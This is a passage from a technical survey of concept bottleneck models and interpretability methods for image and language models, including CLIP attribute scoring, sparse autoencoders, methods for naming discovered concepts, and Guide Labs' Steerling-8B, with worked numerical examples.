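This is because enough scores can preserve the whole image vector, whatever the phrases mean. Suppose CLIP's vectors had only two numbers and an image had the vector (0.8, 0.6). If "doorknob" has the vector (1, 0) and "invoice Tuesday" has (0.6, 0.8), the image scores 0.8 on the first phrase and 0.96 on the second. The first score is the image's first number, and (0.96 − 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 recovers the second. A linear layer can build this calculation into its weights. The version of CLIP in the experiment uses 512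 numbers, so 512 sufficiently different phrases can preserve everything in the image vector.

High accuracy with thousands of concepts, such as the 10,000 that LaBo uses to classify birds, is therefore no evidence that the model relies on the concepts' meanings. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a baseline.

*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found something similar for classification without training, where CLIP picks the class whose description best fits the image. Random words in the descriptions worked as well as GPT-written attributes. But *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) points out that this holds when the description also contains the class name, which may be enough for CLIP to recognise the class. The paper recommends using the images to be classified to help choose the attributes.

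### Using fewer concepts

In Yan and colleagues' test, the random words did far worse than GPT-3's attributes when the list had only 64 phrases. A list that short can't preserve the whole image vector, so the choice of phrases matters. To choose a small set, the researchers train a few vectors to separate the classes while keeping them close to CLIP's text vectors, then replace each one with the nearest attribute on GPT-3's list.

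| Source of the bird attributes | Source of the values | Accuracy with 32 attributes | Accuracy with 312 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People's labels, with their confidence | 9.8% | 43.4% |
| People | CLIP | 28.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-3, then Yan and colleagues' search | CLIP | 60.3% | 65.2% |

The 32-attribute comparison is unfair to the human-labelled attributes, because the researchers selected them by highest total confidence but used a search to find their own attributes that separate the species. They explain CLIP's advantage on the same 312 attributes by noise in people's labels. CLIP's scores may also contain information about the species beyond the attribute (leakage), so higher accuracy doesn't show that CLIP is better at detecting a red belly.

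Another approach limits the number of concepts behind each class. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models*, VLG-CBM, a 2024 model, classifies 75.8% of the birds correctly with about five concepts per class, the same as its average over limits from 5 to 30. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses fewer concepts for easy images than for hard ones. Short explanations are easier to check, but a person still has to check whether the remaining concept values depend on the right things.

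### Scoring patches instead of the whole picture

When CLIP scores attributes on a whole picture, it can give a high score to an elephant's tusks even if they aren't visible, because it has learned that elephants have them. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) therefore cuts each picture into 16 patches and scores the attributes on each patch separately. The model also learns an on-off switch for each attribute, so it can ignore most of them in a given patch.

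With the switches, patches alone gave only 59.6% accuracy on the birds. The full model adds a first stage, which scores the whole picture against the class names and switches some of them on. The model can then use only the attributes that belong to those names. This raised the accuracy of the patch stage to 73.2%, but it brings back some of the original problem, since the likely species again determines which attributes the model can use.

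Panousis and colleagues compared the switched-on attributes with human labels using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes on both lists by the number on at least one. If the model and the worker each mark 30 attributes and share 9, the index is 9/51, or 17.6%. The model averaged that score against the labels for individual bird pictures, while an earlier method that scores whole pictures got 9.5%. On SUN, a collection of scenes, the improvement was smaller, from 15.7% to 16.8%.

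The check on meaning here still uses human labels, although the model doesn't need them for training. The overlap is low, but the workers' labels are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%. ImageNet has no such labels, and the concepts that the model selected there for a Sussex spaniel included "prone to barking", which can't be seen in a patch or a whole photograph.

### Classifying from a written caption

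*Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the fixed list with captions. A model that accepts both images and text writes several captions for each picture, following a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape and texture. A program then replaces class names and names of broader groups with neutral words such as "the object". A second model, which receives only the text, predicts the class from each caption and averages the scores.

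The researchers then find the concepts by deleting phrases from the captions and measuring how far the class score falls. If deleting "red body" from a caption lowers the score for "scarlet tanager" from 4.0 to 1.5, the phrase has an importance of 2.5. They group similar phrases and add up their importance to get a ranked list for each class.

The text-only model classified 76.9% of the birds, 73.9% of the ImageNet pictures and 84.2% of the flowers correctly. Its flower score was lower than those of Label-free CBM (94.4%) and LaBo (96.6%), though the underlying networks differed. Captions may omit details that distinguish similar flowers.

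*Caption Bottleneck Models* calls the design leakage-free because the classifier has no access to the image and can't influence how the captioning model writes. This prevents the two models from developing a code during training. But the captioning model may still recognise a scarlet tanager and write "black wings" because the species has them, even when the wings are out of view. Deleting the species name from the caption doesn't remove details inferred this way.

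The researchers asked GPT-3.5, rather than people, whether each concept was associated with its class. For birds, it answered yes for 92% of the caption concepts and 86% of VLG-CBM's. This test doesn't check whether a concept is visible in the picture. For example, "breeds in Greenland" would deserve a yes for the Arctic tern. The researchers also marked a few examples by hand and found that their concepts were usually visible, while LaBo's sometimes weren't.

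### Proposing concepts without class names

A language model that knows only the word "melanoma" is unlikely to mention a coloured sticker next to the lesion. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, start from unlabelled images instead. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores how well each description picks out its image from a batch:

score = log(match with its own image ÷ sum of the matches with all images in the batch).

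Suppose a batch has three images, and "a bird" matches all of them equally. Its score is ln(1/3), or −1.10. If "red body and black wings" has a match of 8 with its own image and 1 with each of the others, its score is ln(8/10), or −0.22. Xiang and colleagues train the model to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, and repeat the process ten times.

They trained it on unlabelled nature photographs. On all eight datasets tested, a linear classifier using the resulting concepts was more accurate than four earlier concept-based methods. On the bird dataset it reached 85.1%, compared with 74.8% using the same model's concepts before this training. But the classifier uses CLIP's scores for the concepts, so the random-word result is a reason not to treat this accuracy as evidence that the concepts are meaningful. CLIP also supplies the training signal, which rewards phrases that CLIP can match,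 whether or not people would match them the same way.

Ten volunteers compared descriptions written before and after the training for 39 images, and chose the later one as more informative 96% of the time. This preference doesn't show that each concept is visible in the image or that its score depends on it.

The most useful result comes from ISIC, a collection of skin images in which coloured calibration patches appear next to harmless lesions. A classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. S²COPE proposed concepts such as "orange circular marker" without information about the patches. Xiang and colleagues used these concepts to flag training images. Of the flagged images, 95.5% contained a patch, and the method found 83.4% of all images with patches.

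The researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the classifier. They then inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patches made it miss 59.9% of these lesions, compared with 74.9% before the removal, so the classifier remained unsafe. The researchers used existing labels for the patches to decide which groups of concepts to filter out. The method described the patches in words by itself, but recognising that they were a problem took outside knowledge.

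## Can concepts be discovered first and named afterwards?

A list of attributes written in advance may contain concepts that the network can't detect. Several methods therefore use an algorithm to find patterns that a trained network already represents, and a person or another model names them later. As with ACE, nobody has to think of the right concept beforehand, and the final classifier can use a pattern whatever it is called. But a name chosen afterwards is a guess about what the pattern represents, and a wrong guess makes the explanation wrong even if the classifier is accurate.

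### Sparse autoencoders

Most of these methods find their patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. CRAFT's matrix factorisation learns about 25 directions per class, while an SAE can learn thousands, often more than the layer has units, but uses only a few for any one image. The large dictionary reflects a common hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units, which would explain why a single unit often responds to unrelated things.

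An SAE has two layers. From the activations a, the first layer computes an amount hⱼ for each direction in the dictionary and sets negative amounts to zero. The second layer multiplies each direction by its amount and adds up the results to get a reconstruction â. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|,

averaged over many images. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. No labels are necessary.

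Suppose a layer has only two activations, the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and λ = 0.1. There are several ways to describe an image with activations (3, 4).

| Description | Squared error | Sum of amounts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | 0 | 7 | 0.700 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 5 | 0.500 |
| 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.498 |

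The first two descriptions are both exact, but the penalty favours the one that uses a single direction. The penalty also makes the amounts slightly too small, as the last row shows.

Using few directions doesn't guarantee that each one means something to people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites 2026 experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs trained from different random starting points found different features, and random versions did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which builds concepts into its own language models and so has an interest in showing the weaknesses of SAEs, but the results are a good reason to test the discovered concepts instead of trusting the training objective.

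### Naming a direction by its nearest word

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for a large collection of web images. It then compared each direction in the SAE's dictionary with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most common English words, and named the direction after the word with the highest cosine similarity.

If a direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.96. "Fence", at (0, 1), scores 0.80, and "pink", at (1, 0), scores 0.60, so the direction gets the name "striped". If "striped" were missing from the vocabulary, the name would be "fence". The method gives every direction a name, even if no available word fits.

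The amounts of the named concepts then form a concept bottleneck. As in Label-free CBM, a linear layer with a penalty on its weights predicts the class from these amounts. For a photograph of a ball pit, the strongest concepts include "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". The same dictionary works for several datasets, so a new task requires only a new final layer.

Some of the names fit well. For example, the images that most strongly activate "asleep" show sleeping animals of several species. To test this more widely, Rao and colleagues chose concepts with high, medium and low similarity to their names and showed people the images that most strongly activated each concept. People judged whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. They rated the SAE's concepts as significantly more consistent than CLIP's individual units. Consistency fell with similarity to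 the name, so low similarity is a useful warning that the name may not fit and that the concept itself may be inconsistent.

### Making a bottleneck from image segments

Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, start with pieces of images, as ACE does, but use the resulting clusters to build a classifier:

1. Take 50 training images per class.
2. Use a trained segmentation or detection model to find objects and parts, and cut out the rectangle around each one.
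3. Compute CLIP's vector for each cut-out and sort the vectors with k-means, usually into 2,048 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a concept.
4. For a new image x with CLIP vector f(x), compute the value of the concept with centre c as f(x) · c ÷ ‖c‖².
5. Train a linear layer to predict the class from these values, again with a penalty on its weights.
6. Name each centre after the nearest common English word.

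On ImageNet, the method takes its concepts from 96% fewer images than other methods that learn concepts from the training data. Clustering and training take between five minutes and two hours on one graphics card. A user can also remove concepts by typing a word such as "stone", and the program deletes every cluster centre whose similarity to the word exceeds a threshold. This could remove a misleading background quickly, but it would miss a stone wall whose CLIP vector is not similar enough to the word.

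The concepts come from cut-outs, but step 4 uses the vector for the whole image. A high value for a cluster of wheels therefore doesn't prove that a wheel is visible, just as CLIP's score for an elephant's tusks doesn't prove that the tusks are visible. Prasse and colleagues check the location with heatmaps, using pictures from four classes side by side. If a concept matters for one class, its heatmap should be concentrated on the picture of that class. This can show that the evidence comes from the picture of a car, but not that it comes from the wheel in that picture.

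### Treating the name as a hypothesis

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that a name for an SAE direction is only a hypothesis, and that hypotheses of this kind are hard to check. Their method, M-CBM, therefore doesn't use the SAE's values in the finished classifier. It uses the SAE to propose concepts and then trains a new layer to detect them:

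1. Train an SAE on the activations of an ordinary classifier, which need not be CLIP.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten images that strongly activate a direction, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Ask it to name the difference without using a class name, and merge names that mean nearly the same.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, about half of which activate the direction.
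4. Train a concept layer on these labels, followed by a linear classifier.

A model thus turns the discovered concepts into labelled ones. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. During labelling, GPT-4.1 receives both the concept's name and the 25 images that activate its direction most, so its labels may follow those images when the name is vague.

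To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit how many concepts contribute to an answer. They multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the largest four add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is 4. The table gives accuracy when the average count is 5.

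| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, with every concept labelled in all images | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP network | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM is 3 to 7 points less accurate than the ordinary network but more accurate than the other bottlenecks. It beats Discover-then-Name partly because it can start from a network trained on the task itself, while Discover-then-Name works only with CLIP.

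VLG-CBM takes its concepts from a language model and normally labels a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with random words, and it still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy while using an average of one or two concepts per answer. If a concept can be labelled only in pictures of one species, learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. VLG-CBM's high accuracy with five concepts per class is therefore weak evidence that five meaningful concepts are enough.

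M-CBM was more accurate with its real concepts than with random words when three to five concepts contributed to an answer. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. So the names seem to matter when explanations are short, although De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even then random words do much better than chance.

M-CBM's concept layer also predicted GPT-4.1's concept labels well on test images, with an average AUC of 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions. This shows that the network can learn the concepts as GPT-4.1 labels them, but not that the labels are correct.

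The method can expose a classifier's mistakes. In one example, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. But some of the concepts for harmless moles had names about skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting of the skin around the mole. A doctor could easily take such a name as a sign that the classifier is biased, when the concept may just be misnamed.

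### Adding concepts until the errors shrink

A person can't realistically check 2,648 names. *AnyBottle* therefore starts from an SAE's dictionary and selects a small number of concepts for the task. It uses an ordinary classifier as a "teacher" and adds one concept per round:

1. Fit a linear model that predicts the teacher's class scores from the concepts selected so far. The remaining errors form a table R, with one row per image and one column per class.
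2. Take the images with the largest errors and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current concepts.
3. Among the concepts active in those regions, add the one with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖ ÷ ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists concept j's values for all the images.

Suppose the linear model's scores for "golf ball" are too low by 2, 0 and 2 on three images. A concept for small spheres has the values 1, 0 and 1, so its score is (2 + 2) ÷ √2, or 2.83. A grass concept with the values 1, 1 and 1 scores 4 ÷ √3, or 2.31. The method would add the sphere concept, because spheres appear in exactly the images where the model's scores are too low. In an actual run on ten ImageNet classes, it added a concept for toothed chains in round 11, which helped with chainsaws, and one for small spheres in round 15, which helped with golf balls.

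After the selection, training repeatedly cuts the list of concepts off at a random point, so the classifier learns to work with only the first few. It can then stop as soon as it is confident enough. It reached 90% confidence with two concepts for one picture of a gorilla, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a picture of a polar bear.

Across six image datasets, the method selected 145 concepts on average, and its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. Random selection used 231 concepts on average and lost 2.1 points. On three of the datasets, the first 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the model's full accuracy. Skin lesions were much harder, requiring 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. The method also works on text. On a set of news articles, it used 94 concepts and was almost equally accurate to a classifier that used all 31,477 in the SAE's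 dictionary.

More careful naming becomes practical when there are only a few dozen concepts. An automated agent can generate or edit images to test whether a concept depends on colour or shape, for example, and a person can then review the names. *AnyBottle* leaves open how accurate people would judge these automated names to be.

The method selects concepts for how well they reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and the teacher may be relying on the wrong features. If it recognises basketball by the players' jerseys, the method is likely to select a concept for jerseys. That is desirable in an explanation of the teacher, but anyone who plans to use the new classifier has to find the jersey concept on the list and decide whether to remove it.

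### Does each discovered concept have one meaning?

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues also tested five bottlenecks with discovered concepts: Discover-then-Name, DCBM, SALF-CBM (which learns its concepts with CLIP), MSAE and CFM. MSAE and CFM use Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. These SAEs have nested sets of directions, and each set has to reconstruct the activations by itself. This encourages the smallest set to cover general concepts and leaves finer distinctions to the larger ones.

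The first test measured coherence. For each image in which a concept was active, the researchers used a heatmap to find the region responsible. They turned the regions into vectors with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Coherence was low for all five models, and lower on the two part datasets than on the bird dataset. MSAE had the highest average, but some of its concepts were highly coherent and others not at all.

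On the part datasets, Discover-then-Name, DCBM and SALF-CBM had low coherence for nearly every concept. Alshami and colleagues suggest this is partly because most of the models use a single vector for the whole image, which loses detail about small parts. CFM keeps separate vectors for different regions. Imprecise heatmaps could also lower the scores, as in the benchmark's grounding tests.

The second test looks for concepts with mixed meanings, such as one that responds to both wheels and faces. The researchers took the 15 images that activate each concept most, sorted the vectors of the relevant regions into two to six groups, and measured how clearly the groups separate. If a region is on average 0.2 away from the others in its group and 0.8 away from those in the nearest other group, its separation is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. A concept counts as mixed if its average separation exceeds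 a threshold.

MSAE and CFM had the smallest share of mixed concepts on all three datasets, and the pattern held when two other vision networks replaced DINOv2. But the measure can't distinguish a concept with one clear meaning from one with none. If the 15 regions all differ from one another without forming groups, the separation is low and the concept isn't counted as mixed. Given how low the coherence scores are, some of the concepts not counted as mixed may have no clear meaning.

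Alshami and colleagues also tried an existing language-based score. A vision-language model describes the regions in short phrases, a program merges phrases with the same meaning, and the score rises with the variety of the remaining phrases. By this measure, all five models had very mixed concepts, and MSAE and CFM were among the worst. This contradicts user studies by the developers of several of these models, in which people found the concepts consistent.

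Language may be the source of the problem. A concept for round shapes could produce the phrases "wheel", "plate" and "clock", even though the regions are all round. The language-based score also depends on how the program cuts the regions out of the image. Alshami and colleagues introduced the visual measure because of this disagreement. That is a weak reason to trust it, since a measure can be designed to give the expected result, but their user study is better evidence. Both scores agreed with people's judgements to a statistically significant degree, the visual one somewhat more closely, so the language-based score is still somewhat informative.

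### Features without a good name

Naming a direction by its nearest word works only if a suitable word exists. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that existing words are not enough. A network that distinguishes 200 species of bird might use a particular curve of the beak that has no common name. The nearest word would be "beak", but every bird has a beak, so that label would not tell readers which feature the network detects.

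A larger vocabulary would solve part of the problem. Rao and colleagues expect it to considerably improve the names they give concepts, and GPT-4.1 can write a phrase where one word is too vague. But no phrase will help if people see nothing in common among the images that activate a direction.

People can also learn to recognise a feature that has no name. De Santis and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. If people can learn to recognise a feature from examples, it can serve as a concept, and someone can name it later. Otherwise, an accurate explanation can only state how much of the model's answer depends on the feature.

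### Labelled and discovered concepts in one language model

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is the largest attempt so far to combine labelled concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder that nobody has to name. It is a language model with 8 billion parameters, so its concepts are properties of text, such as "SQL Query Keywords". Just before the model predicts a word, its activations h split into three parts:

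h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a sum of directions for labelled concepts, each multiplied by the probability that the concept is present. The second part, u, is a similar sum for discovered concepts. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The model uses at most 32 of about 33,000 labelled concepts and at most 128 of about 100,000 discovered ones at a time. Because the final layer is linear, the score of each possible next word is the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual.

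Guide Labs used another model to label the training text, more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The labels record that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where. Training therefore combines the probabilities for the individual tokens into one for the passage:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

Token probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 give the passage a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.78. The passage gets the same value even if the 0.7 is assigned to the wrong token. Image labels that don't mark where a part is have the same weakness.

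The discovered concepts learn to represent what the labelled ones leave out, and another loss term penalises overlap between the two groups. Guide Labs names a discovered concept by looking at the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a concept for British spellings, one for "you" in six languages and one for typing errors.

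Most discovered concepts scored 0.20 to 0.30 on an automatic measure of coherence, while most labelled ones scored 0.35 to 0.45. A language model rated both groups at about 7 to 8 out of 10 for how clear-cut they were. But it rated them from only their names and top tokens, so the ratings don't show whether a concept is active in the right passages.

### How much of the output goes through the concepts, and at what cost

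Guide Labs measures how much of the output comes from concepts by adding the absolute values of three contributions to a word's score: labelled concepts, discovered concepts and the residual. On average, the two kinds of concept together account for 87.6% of the total and the residual for 12.4%. The combined figure doesn't give the share from labelled concepts, the only ones whose meaning people fixed in advance.

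The measure can also understate the importance of the residual. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5 to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is then 9/10, but half of the final score of 2 comes from the residual. Guide Labs tried removing the residual, which raises the share to 100% by definition, but the model's performance suffered too much.

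The concept module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six older open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, and their training data differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the concepts lower performance.

Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module. It reports that the module changed how fast performance improves with computing power by only a small, fixed amount. In these experiments, the concept measures also improved as the models grew. If that continues, the relative burden of adding the module would be lower for larger models, although someone would still have to label a very large amount of text.

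### Are the labels true of the computation?

A model might learn to produce the right labels because training rewards them, but generate its words by a process that the labels don't describe. Guide Labs can reply that the concepts are part of the sum that produces the word scores, so their contributions are exact.

However, like the leftover part in MCD, the residual contains whatever the concepts miss, so the sum would be exact even if someone replaced every concept direction in the finished model with a random one.

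Only training gives the concepts a real role. Guide Labs randomly switches off parts of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it. The concepts' share of 87.6% is some evidence that this worked, but it doesn't rule out leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Its calculated contribution would be correct even though its name left out the gender information.

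To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first replaced all the predicted values of the labelled concepts with the values from the labels, much as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. It gradually reduced the share of values it replaced to half, and then to none. In the last stage, the model could again adjust its concept values to predict words better, even if they then differed from the labels.

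Interventions test the names more directly. Guide Labs added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's activations and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present in the text | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept direction added | 1.07 | 0.97 |
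| Concept direction added, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The directions clearly influence what the model writes, which would be unlikely if the names were unrelated to them. But before the further training, the method often failed for less frequent concepts, and about a third never became active however strongly Guide Labs added their directions. The further training included four short phases in which the model learned to respond to added directions. Even after this training, the text was of lower quality than what the earlier version of the model wrote when its prompt included a description of the concept.

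A model trained to write about sports when someone adds the "sports" direction may not use that direction the same way when it writes about sports unprompted. Researchers could test this by removing the direction while the model writes such a text, keeping the residual fixed, and checking whether the sports content disappears and everything else stays the same.
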